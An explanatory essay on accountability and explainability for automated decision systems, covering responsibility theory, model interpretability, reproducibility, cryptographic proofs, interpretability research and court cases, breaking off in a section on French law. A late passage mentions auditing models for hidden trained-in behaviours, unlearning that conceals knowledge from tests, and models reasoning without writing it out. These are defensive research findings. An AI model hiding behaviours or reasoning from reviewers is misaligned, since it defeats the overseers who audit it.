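# Human checking and a named responsible person as grounds for trust in machine-learning systems

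## What is the claim, and where did it come from?

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people or actions. Banks use such systems to grant loans, employers use them to sort job applications, and judges in several American states consult them on how likely a defendant is to reoffend. According to a long-standing view, such a system deserves trust only if people check its work and a named person, able to follow or reproduce what it did, answers for the result. Parts of this view now appear in international agreements. It combines several claims, some about how machines and people behave and others about what people owe one another, and good evidence for one claim gives little support to the others.

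### Written rules and learned models

The simplest systems apply rules that somebody wrote. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023), the philosopher Trystan Goetze describes a lending program that gathers the applicant's details, pulls a credit report and decides based on the credit score. If the program refuses everyone below a cut-off, an official can compare the score with the cut-off and see whether the program applied the rule correctly. The cut-off may be unfair, but somebody chose it and can defend it or change it.

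A learned model is built differently. Its developers collect past cases, such as old loans with a record of who repaid, and pick a general formula that contains many adjustable numbers. A training program runs a past case through the formula, compares the output with what actually happened, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with case after case, often millions of times. No person chooses the final numbers, although the developers choose the data, the formula and the measure of success.

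This is why the makers may be unable to say why the model gave a particular output. They can print every number and rerun every multiplication, but the numbers have no labels, such as "too much debt for this income", that would explain a decision to a rejected applicant. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, contrasts this with older systems, where experts programmed a decision tree and anyone could trace the path through it. With machine learning, the developers understand the statistical process in general but not how it arrived at its decision about one person. This is more true of large models than of small ones, some of which fit on a page.

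### Trust, blame and payment

Reliance means acting on the expectation that something will work, as people do with lifts and alarm clocks. Trust also requires someone whom others can hold to a commitment. In her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust", the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished the two by how people react to failure. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down. By this distinction, a run of good test results can justify relying on a model, but it does not give people anyone they can hold to a commitment.

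Emanuel Moss, in *Trust Is Not Enough* (2023), uses "trust" in almost the opposite sense. For Moss, trusting developers means relying on them to limit the harm, and the public also needs the power to hold them accountable, whether or not they are willing. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since both uses of the word require someone to be accountable.

"Answering" can mean three things: moral responsibility, answerability or liability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts hold that a person is morally responsible, and so a fit target for praise or blame, if they had some control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and acted freely. Answerability is a duty to give reasons and an account to the people affected, which Coeckelbergh bases on the position of those people. A judge who relies on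 a risk score without knowing how it was produced does not fully know what she is doing, and she also cannot give an explanation to a defendant who asks for one. Liability means that someone can be made to pay compensation, punished or otherwise sanctioned.

Blame, answerability and liability do not always go together. A parent whose child does some damage owes the victim an apology and an explanation, even though, as Goetze points out, nobody blames the parent as they would if the parent had done it. Under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay for an injury even if nobody has shown that it did anything wrong. A firm that manipulates its users may deserve blame but owe no compensation if no court recognises the harm. Many authors use "accountability" for some mixture of the three. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, distinguish accountability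 from liability more sharply than most. In their account, accountable parties are blameworthy ones who step forward to answer, and liable parties step forward to compensate victims.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A machine cannot answer for what it does.
2. A system deserves trust only if someone catches its errors and someone answers for them.
3. A person who can follow or reproduce the process is the one able to catch its errors.
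4. That person should be named before any harm occurs.

An automated decision system deserves trust only if people check its work and a named person is responsible for the result. That person must be able to follow or reproduce what the system did.

The claim that a machine cannot answer for its decisions is largely factual. Goetze supports it with the example of a loan applicant, who can ask a human adviser for reasons and, if the reasons are poor, complain to a supervisor or a regulator. The applicant can also mention being a student and get a better offer, while a program with no field for that information cannot use it. Language models have weakened this part of the case, because they accept almost anything a person types and will produce reasons on request. But a model still faces no consequences for giving a bad reason, and the applicant can press only the people who run it for a better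 one.

Most philosophers agree that current computers cannot bear moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some argue that a machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer, and others that it does not understand the meaning of the information it processes. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders dissented in 2004, proposing that people treat artificial agents as accountable but not responsible. People could then modify or delete a program much as they correct a dog that damages property. Deborah Johnson objected that this draws attention away from the people who built and deployed the agents. Joanna Bryson defines a moral agent as something that a society deems responsible for its actions. On her definition, a society chooses whether to hold a machine responsible, so the premise that machines cannot bear responsibility is partly a recommendation. She recommends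 the same thing, because she sees no good reason to build machines that compete with people for moral standing.

The demand that someone catch errors and answer for them is a moral one. Goetze argues that accuracy alone does not meet it, because even the most accurate system will make some mistakes and a technically correct output can still do harm. Moss adds that some of what these systems predict is too random for anyone to reduce the error rate below a certain level. A critic could accept all of this and reply that it supports a compensation fund. Victims would be paid without anyone in particular having to explain anything, and people might reasonably keep using the system. Whether that would leave out something important depends on how much weight one gives to being owed reasons as well as money.

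The main factual claim is that a person who can follow the process is the one able to catch its errors. It involves two predictions, that some person can follow or reproduce what the system did and that such a person will notice when it has gone wrong. The second seems doubtful because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. The conclusion also does not follow if the claim is only that such a person *can* catch errors, because something else might catch them too, such as a test on thousands of past cases. An "only if" conclusion requires the much stronger claim that nothing else can catch them.

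Naming the responsible person beforehand seems fairer than picking somebody after an accident, because people know in advance what they will have to answer for. It is also meant to make that person check more carefully. But the proposal assumes that the same person should both check for errors and answer for them. The earlier steps don't require this, since an auditor could catch the errors while a chief executive answers for them.

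### The page attributed to IBM

The best-known statement of the view is a single page that people usually cite as an IBM document from 1979. It says that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision".

Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, collects the little that is known about the sheet's origin. A Twitter user called bumblebike appears to have been the first to post the image online, in February 2017, and said it came from a 1979 internal IBM training. Jonty Wareing, who also looked into its origin, reported that someone had found the sheet among their father's work documents. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. Wareing wrote to IBM's corporate archives, where an archivist searched the collection several times and found nothing. The failed search is only weak evidence against the sheet's authenticity, because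 branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived.

Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's own website, opens with the sentence and credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". This probably does not confirm the origin, since the article dates from January 2025, almost eight years after the photograph began circulating. Goetze calls the same sheet a slide from a presentation, so the sources also disagree about what kind of document it was.

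The physical evidence is slightly better. In *IBM*, a thread on the fact-checking forum Metabunk, one contributor reproduces text that shows faintly through the paper from another page. According to this text, titled "The computer mandate", the computer has whatever authority its social environment allows, its responsibility is to perform as the programmer directed, and its accountability is "none whatsoever". The contributor takes this text and the punched holes in the sheet as signs of a real training document rather than an elaborate hoax. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't establish the document's date.

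The same contributor rejects the sheet's conclusion, arguing that whoever delegated authority to the tool is certainly accountable. If a computer cannot answer for a decision, someone else must if anyone is to, but that does not rule out letting the computer decide. The ban also requires the premise that whoever makes a decision must answer for it, and organisations break that rule every day when a manager answers for the work of subordinates.

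The sheet is also unlikely to be the origin of the idea, though it gave the view a slogan. Its first known public appearance was in 2017, two decades after philosophers had worked out the problem in print.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum did much of that earlier work in "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996). She worried that computers were making people less likely to come forward and answer for harm, and she blamed four barriers. She later worked with Cooper and colleagues to revise all four for machine learning.

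Nissenbaum called one barrier the problem of many hands. No single person in a software company makes all the decisions, separate teams write separate modules, the product depends on other companies' software, and the fault may lie in the hardware. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a standard example, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Investigators found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, inflated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. They concluded that it was hard to blame any one person.

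Machine learning spreads the work of building a system across more people. One group frames the problem and picks the data, another trains the model, and a third monitors it in use. Many teams start from a general-purpose model that a large company has already trained, and many people worked on that model too. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing a harm back through all these contributions as a technical challenge that people can address, rather than a limit on what anyone can know.

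One excuse for software failures was that software always contains bugs. In Nissenbaum's phrase, people accepted bugs as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". In 1996 a sceptic could call this excuse an evasion. It has since become more credible, because a learned model makes statistical errors even when everyone has done their job. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. If it performs as expected, its developers can describe each missed tumour as one of the errors they predicted.

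The same example shows the computer as scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal part but intends nothing. With a learned model, developers can blame the mathematics. They may treat the six per cent error rate as a fixed property of the system, although people decided it was good enough for release. They can also blame chance, because many training programs shuffle the order of the past cases, and a different order can produce a tumour detector that performs noticeably differently. Cooper and colleagues point out that a developer whose appeal to the overall error rate fails to satisfy a patient can call the individual mistake a bug, and can return to the error rate if that fails too.

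Nissenbaum's remaining barrier, ownership without liability, has less to do with the technology. Software companies claimed strong property rights in their products while their licences disclaimed responsibility for how the products performed. Cooper and colleagues find that companies still do this. They also find that vendors now cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, and that makers of vehicles and robots shift blame onto the human user, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

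This literature supports the first half of the argument better than the second. It explains why so often nobody answers for harm and why somebody should have to, but it does not recommend a single named person. Nissenbaum thought that searching for the one party who must pay lets everyone else avoid responsibility, and she wanted everyone connected with an outcome to answer for it. Cooper and colleagues likewise suggest that many or all of those involved could count as accountable. For compensation, they favour strict liability for those best placed to prevent the harm, so that victims do not bear the cost of bad luck and nobody has to prove fault. They also want standing institutions to settle who answers, for what, to whom and under which circumstances, whereas an engineer's name on a form would settle only who answers.

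### How principles documents joined the two demands

Being able to understand a system and having someone answer for it are separate demands, and for a long time different people made them. Around 2016, statements of ethical principles began to include both.

*Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* (2016) is an early example of the claim. Nicholas Diakopoulos, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues wrote it for developers and product managers. By then, automated decisions already ranged from pricing to criminal sentencing, according to the entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The paper's principles are responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. It says there is "always a human ultimately responsible" and that "The algorithm did it" is no excuse, even where the system learned its behaviour from data.

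The word "always" is questionable as a description of the world, and philosophers who write about responsibility gaps deny it. The authors seem to have meant something more practical. In an article excerpted by The Living Library, they explain that every system needs a person with the authority to deal with its bad effects in good time, and they add that this is "not a statement about legal responsibility". They leave the question of whether that person can also follow the model to the separate principle of explainability, which concerns what the people affected should be able to learn.

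Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls brought the two demands closer in "A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society" (2019). They compared six prominent sets of AI principles and found that most of the content fitted the four traditional principles of medical ethics (do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy, be just). They called the remainder explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. The pairing makes sense, since a person who must answer for a system will struggle to do so without some idea of how it works. But using one word for both makes it easy to assume that meeting one demand also meets the other. A company can publish a full technical account of a model without naming anyone responsible for it, or it can name a director who has never read the account.

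The most widely endorsed wording comes from the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. The Recommendation says that people may choose to rely on AI systems for efficacy, but that "an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". It asks states to make sure that they can attribute responsibility, at any stage of a system's life, to physical persons or to existing legal entities. A corporation is a legal entity, so a state can meet this request without anyone identifying an individual. The Recommendation also counts oversight by the public, not just by individuals, as human oversight, and it allows the degree of explainability to vary with context because explainability can conflict with privacy, safety or security.

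A less famous passage of the Recommendation is closer to the full argument. Under it, people whose rights or freedoms a decision affects should be able to learn the reasons for the decision and take their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct it. This means a particular person, chosen in advance, who must listen and can act, but who need not be able to reproduce what the model did.

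## Can a person reproduce or follow what a learned model does?

The full argument sets a higher standard than UNESCO's Recommendation because it requires the named person to be able to "follow or reproduce" what the system did. That phrase covers three abilities: working through the whole calculation by hand, running the system again and getting the same output, and understanding the reasons for the output well enough to judge them. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, an engineer can rerun a large model in seconds without knowing why it turned down a loan applicant. A doctor may recognise that a model's reason is a bad one without being able to do the calculation.

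### Working through the calculation by hand

Machine-learning researchers call a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The definition comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), and researchers still use it. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can inspect each tree whole and calculate its output.

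A person can easily reproduce some medical scores. For years doctors used a five-item score called CHADS2 to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more each add one point, and a previous stroke adds two. An 80-year-old with diabetes and a previous stroke scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. A doctor can do this in less than a minute, and if a colleague gets 3, they can find the mistake together.

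A language model is at the other extreme. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer multiplies nearly every weight (the adjustable numbers that training has set) by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes about two operations per weight. A model with one billion weights, which is small by current standards, therefore needs about two billion operations per token. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a person doing one operation per second without sleeping would need

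2,000,000,000 ÷ 31,600,000 ≈ 63 years

for a single token, and more than 12,000 years for an answer of 200 tokens.

Lipton admits that what counts as a "reasonable" time is subjective, but he points out that human limits restrict how much people can disagree about it. The language model takes over thirty million times as long as the stroke score, and no sensible definition of "reasonable" is broad enough to include both.

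Whether a person can follow a model depends less on its type than on its size. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently understandable, because a large enough one can be harder to take in than a compact neural network. He also notes that a decision tree can be easy to use even when it is too large to read in full. If each decision takes 20 yes-or-no questions, a loan officer can answer them and confirm that an applicant ends up at "refuse", but a full tree of that depth has over a million possible endings, too many for anyone to read. The officer could therefore vouch for that decision but not for the whole policy.

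Someone who had spent 63 years computing the word "declined" still could not tell the applicant why, because the numbers have no labels.

### Running the system again

A computer can repeat a model's calculation far faster than a person can, but it needs the exact weights, the complete input, the same settings and software version, and often the same type of chip. For a chatbot, the input includes any hidden instructions that the company placed before the user's message and any documents that the system looked up. Language models usually also need a random seed, because the model gives a probability for each possible next token and a program then picks one at random. The seed is the starting number from which the program generates its random picks. If nobody saved all of this at the time, an investigator generally can't recover it later. A company that has since replaced the model may be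 unable to repeat its own decision from last year.

An operator can switch the random draw off and always take the most probable token. One would expect identical answers after that, but hosted models often still differ between runs. This is because of how computers round. They store most numbers with a fixed number of digits, in a format called floating point, and they round after every addition. Imagine a machine that keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

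- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4: the first sum is 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding 0.4 gives 100.4 again, so the answer is **100**.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4): the first sum is 0.8. Adding it to 100 gives 100.8, so the answer is **101**.

Real chips keep more digits, but the same thing happens in the last few. A company that hosts a model processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change how the chip splits up its sums, which changes the order of the additions. The effect is usually too small to matter, but occasionally two candidate tokens are almost tied and the rounding decides which scores higher. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so two answers to the same prompt then diverge.

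For "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference" (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked one open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. The answers first differed at the 103rd token, where most gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and a few as "New York City". After the team rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. Exact repetition is therefore an engineering choice that reduces speed, and a customer who rents access to somebody else's model can't make that choice.

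A successful rerun is good evidence that the record is genuine and that nobody altered the output afterwards. It is not evidence that the output was right, because a wrong output can be reproduced too. Reruns are more useful when the investigator changes part of the input. If a bank reruns a refused application with a different postcode and the model approves it, the bank has evidence that the postcode affected the decision, without having to look inside the model. A single comparison is enough only if repeated runs of the same application give the same result. Otherwise, the investigator has to run each version many times and compare the approval rates.

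### Judging the reasons

The philosopher von Eschenbach (2021) argues in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* that people cannot properly trust a system whose way of reaching results is hidden from them, however reliable it is. In von Eschenbach's example, a client who cares about climate change gives a stockbroker money to invest, and the broker earns a good return by putting it into coal. The client may fairly feel betrayed, because trust covers how and why somebody does a job as well as whether the job gets done.

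I think the example supports a weaker conclusion. The client would discover the betrayal from a list of holdings, without knowing how the broker's brain works. Lipton makes the related point that people are not transparent in any of his technical senses. They explain their decisions afterwards, and those explanations probably don't describe how their brains reached the decisions. If such explanations are good enough for a broker, we should expect a model to provide reasons that someone can check, rather than a view of every step.

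Lipton recounts a better example of the need for reasons, a model described by Rich Caruana and colleagues that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The model assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was accurate for the hospital records it had learned from, because doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them had survived. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatic patients would have got less of the treatment that was keeping them alive. Testing the model on more of the same records would not have exposed the problem, since the pattern held there too, but a doctor who could see the rule would have objected to it immediately.

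A person can follow a model's arithmetic correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the world. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and Lipton warns that a weight can change sign depending on which other inputs the model includes. For example, vaccination might appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

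The philosopher Scott Robbins raises a more general difficulty in "A Misdirected Principle with a Catch" (2019). A person who must vouch for every consideration behind a decision must already know which considerations are acceptable. But if people know this, Robbins argues, they can write the considerations into an ordinary program and don't need a learned model. Machine learning is valuable because it can use patterns that nobody was able to specify, and nobody can vouch for those patterns.

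I think this is partly right, but people can often recognise a bad reason that they would never have thought to list. No doctor would have written "do not treat asthma as protective" into a specification, but any doctor could reject the idea that asthma is protective on sight. People may also know which factors should count but not how much, and a training program can estimate the weights from data. For example, the clinical factors in a stroke score are all familiar, and the hard part is weighting them.

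The objection is much harder to answer when a model's advantage comes from patterns that nobody knew about. Von Eschenbach describes Deep Patient, a neural network that learned from the records of 700,000 patients and predicted conditions such as schizophrenia and some cancers better than simpler methods, though its developers could not explain how. Even if somebody extracted the pattern behind a schizophrenia prediction, a psychiatrist might be unable to tell whether it was a discovery or a result of how one hospital keeps its records. She would have to test it on new patients, and her trust in the pattern would then rest mostly on the test results rather than on her understanding.

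### The case for using only models that people can read

In "Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead" (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should mostly avoid using models they cannot follow for high-stakes decisions. She criticizes the common practice of keeping a complicated model and attaching an explanation to it, usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the explanation matched the original in every case, she argues, nobody would need the original. So the explanation must be wrong about the original some of the time, and the person relying on it will not know when.

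One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica could not see the formula, so they fitted a model to the scores. Von Eschenbach reports that they found black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to receive a higher score, even after adjusting for prior crimes, later offences, age and gender. Rudin replied that this finding described ProPublica's model. COMPAS might depend on age in a more complicated way than the journalists had assumed, so part of the apparent effect of race could be an effect of age. Because the formula was secret, neither side could easily settle the matter.

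Rudin also argues that a model can be both accurate and clear, at least for data that comes in meaningful columns such as age and number of arrests. Her example is a short list of rules that predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no rearrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, whose questionnaire covers more than a hundred items. Her explanation is that a limited set of data usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, some of which are likely to be simple. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well. Her milder alternative would require sellers of black boxes to report how well a readable model did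 on the same task.

The argument is strong for the cases it was made for. A person can check the rule list against a defendant's file in seconds, notice a mistyped age, and object that the rule treats young men more harshly than young women. The objection that simple models must be worse also has little force where someone has tried one and found that it performed no worse than a complex model.

The case for readable models is weaker for tasks like reading X-rays or translating contracts, which nobody can reduce to a short list of rules. Rudin's group has built image models that justify a label by pointing to similar parts of known pictures ("this beak looks like that beak"), but a neural network still determines what counts as similar. Where no readable model performs nearly as well, banning opaque ones would do some harm and could lead to deaths if the task is diagnosis. Some philosophers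 would accept a well-tested opaque system instead. Readable models are also easier to game. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has cited interpretability as a reason for its choice of model, and Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their scores by asking for higher credit limits, which doesn't make them more likely to repay.

### What people did with a model they could see

Rudin's proposal also relies on people making good use of a model they can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model, which added a fixed amount for each feature of the flat, including $350,000 per bathroom.

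The researchers varied only how they presented the model. Participants saw a version with either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight, and they saw either the amount the model attached to each feature or only the final price. For ordinary flats, all four versions predicted the same rounded price, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from the presentation.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then judged twelve more. About 250 had no model. The rest guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own price estimate. The last two flats were unusual, with one bedroom and two or three bathrooms, and the model priced both much too high because it added the full amount for every bathroom.

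People who saw the two-feature model and its workings were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary flats, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box followed theirs. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions instead of adjusting them.

On the flat with three bathrooms, people who could see the model's workings did worse than people who saw a black box, because they stayed closer to the model's inflated price. On the flat with two bathrooms, the researchers found no significant difference in how far people departed from the model's price. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country, gave similar results.

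The later experiments suggest that people who could see the model's workings were less able to correct its mistakes because the extra detail distracted them. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who could see its workings then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments had. In the fourth, the researchers told some participants in a note that the flat was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the workings essentially disappeared.

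The participants were members of the public paid a couple of dollars to price flats, and the researchers had invented the three-bathroom flat, so it had no true price. An experienced valuer would probably have noticed the bathrooms. Understanding a model can still help people find its errors, as the asthma case shows. But the experiment is a serious problem for the argument's assumption that whoever can follow the process will catch the mistakes. These participants could follow a two-line sum, and many still accepted a bad result. Prompting them to look at the flat helped, but the people who wrote the prompt already knew which flats were odd.

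### Proving that everyone got the same rule

Some complaints can be checked without understanding the model. A rejected applicant may suspect that officials bent the rules, perhaps by running a different program on her file or by repeating a lottery until a friend won. In "Accountable Algorithms" (2017), Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues address this suspicion with a requirement they call procedural regularity, which an authority meets if it fixed its rule before seeing the cases and then applied that same rule to every case.

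They propose to prove this with cryptography, even when the rule has to stay secret. The authority first commits to its program. It takes the program, including any learned weights, adds a long random number, and feeds both into a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. It then publishes the string. Outsiders can't work out the program from the string, and the authority can't find a different program that gives the same string, so it can't secretly switch programs later. It commits to each applicant's data in the same way.

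After making its decisions, the authority publishes a zero-knowledge proof for each one. Such a proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man doubts that two balls, one red and one green, are different. He holds them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. His friend then tells him whether he swapped them. A friend who was only guessing would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts, so after 20 correct answers the man can be confident that the balls differ, although he still doesn't know which one is red.

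For a decision, the authority must prove that the committed program, run on the committed data, gives the announced result. Software turns the calculation into a very large set of equations that hold only if every step was correct, and the checker tests them at random points that the authority could not have predicted. If the decision involves a lottery, the authority also commits to a random seed, then combines it with a number drawn in public, so it cannot pick the winners by picking the seed.

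These proofs work even for a model that nobody understands, because a neural network with frozen weights is as fixed a rule as a points score. They are slow to produce for large models. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in 2024 that they could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, while the run itself takes a fraction of a second. The proofs use whole numbers instead of floating point. This also removes the rounding problem that makes hosted models' results hard to reproduce, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order.

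The proof does not show that the committed rule is fair, accurate or legal, or that the data are true. Kroll, Huey and colleagues used the example of the lottery in which the US State Department gives out some immigrant visas. In 2011 the department cancelled a draw because a programming error caused most of the winners to come from the first two days of a month-long application period. If the department had committed to that program beforehand, it could have proved that it had applied the same faulty program to everybody.

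In a later paper he wrote alone, *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that people worry too much about opaque models. He claims that no system is wholly inscrutable, because its owners decided it was fit for some purpose and can be made to give their reasons. Outsiders can also examine the design documents, the tests and the results across many cases. He imagines a credit model that has learned to favour well-dressed borrowers. Good clothes correlate with income but do not make anyone creditworthy, so a competent review would reject the model before anyone used it. He considers it malpractice for a company to deploy a model without such a review and then use its complexity as an excuse.

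Kroll and von Eschenbach mostly disagree about what needs to be understood. Von Eschenbach thinks that deep learning may never be transparent, even to experts. Kroll accepts that learned models are generally hard to understand mechanically, but says that a good account of their purpose and testing matters more. I think he is right for a regulator, but his answer is less satisfying for a borrower who wants to know why she was refused. A reviewer also can't reject the clothing rule without first finding it, which may take a lucky guess about what to test or some way of looking inside the model.

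### How much researchers could read by late 2026

Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that studies how learned models work internally, and in 2026 some researchers in the field became markedly more optimistic. Much of the news was about neurons, the small units in a language model that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and produce a number called an activation. A strongly activated neuron pushes the model's later calculations in a fixed direction, for example towards words about boats. If each neuron had one recognisable job, researchers could hope to understand a network part by part.

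For years, researchers thought it was hopeless to try to follow what a neural network does. In an early image model, one neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The popular explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts and studied its output instead of the original neurons. This method is open to Rudin's objection to explanations that only imitate the original model.

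Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found in January that untangling features might be unnecessary, because a model's own neurons described its workings as compactly as the untangled features did. In October Cammarata (2026), who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative activations, which he calls "poles", in the open model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function and another 7 per cent have two related functions, while 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable on its most generous measure.

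Cammarata attributes many apparently random mixtures to how the neurons developed. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job.

Two more detailed studies followed in November. At Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another open model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron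 Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellows programme, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron that seemed to mix unrelated concepts was promoting the same word, "John", for both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

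Researchers have made real progress and can now label many of the numbers inside a network, so the old claim that these numbers have no labels needs qualifying. But a label for each part doesn't explain a decision. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, 320 neurons per layer still mattered for every token. Such models have dozens of layers, so a reviewer would face thousands of labelled neurons for each word of an answer. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons per token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

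Other researchers doubt that the field is close to understanding whole models. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can be partly reconciled, because a person can know what most parts of a model do without knowing why the model produced a particular output.

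Partial results may be more useful to the person responsible for a system than the prospect of a complete account. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours trained into a model. They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and a low score on a test of that knowledge would not reveal this. For the more routine task of detecting harmful text, selected neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

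Teams at the large companies have moved towards such limited uses. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their group at Google DeepMind had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team there had aimed to understand the mechanisms fully, and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

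Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is the only way to follow a model without special tools. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models improve at this, a reviewer who reads only the written reasoning may miss more of what produced the answer and will depend on specialists to find the rest.

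## When must officials be able to explain an algorithm's decision?

Courts have had to rule on opaque systems before researchers understand them. Since 2017, judges in the United States, Italy and the European Union have heard cases involving teachers whom software had marked for dismissal or posted far from home, and a woman who could not get a €10 phone contract. A French court considered the question when reviewing a bill, before any authority had used the powers it would grant. All of these courts held that someone must be able to account for a system's output, but they disagreed about who must do so and whether it requires rerunning the calculation, giving reasons or handing over evidence.

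### France: who controls the rules?

In 2018 the French parliament passed a data protection law that allowed public authorities to decide individual cases by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged it before the Conseil constitutionnel, which checks new laws against the constitution. They argued that an authority using such an algorithm would give up its power to assess each person's situation. They objected especially to self-learning algorithms that can revise their own rules, because an authority using one would not know which rule it had applied and could not publish the rule in advance.

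The Conseil constitutionnel, in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*, upheld the provision but attached conditions. The authority must define the rules and criteria beforehand. Each decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the person affected can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. If that person appeals to the administration, officials must decide the appeal without relying on the algorithm alone. The algorithm may not use sensitive data such as health or religion. The authority cannot base a decision on an algorithm alone if disclosing how the algorithm works would breach a legally protected secret.

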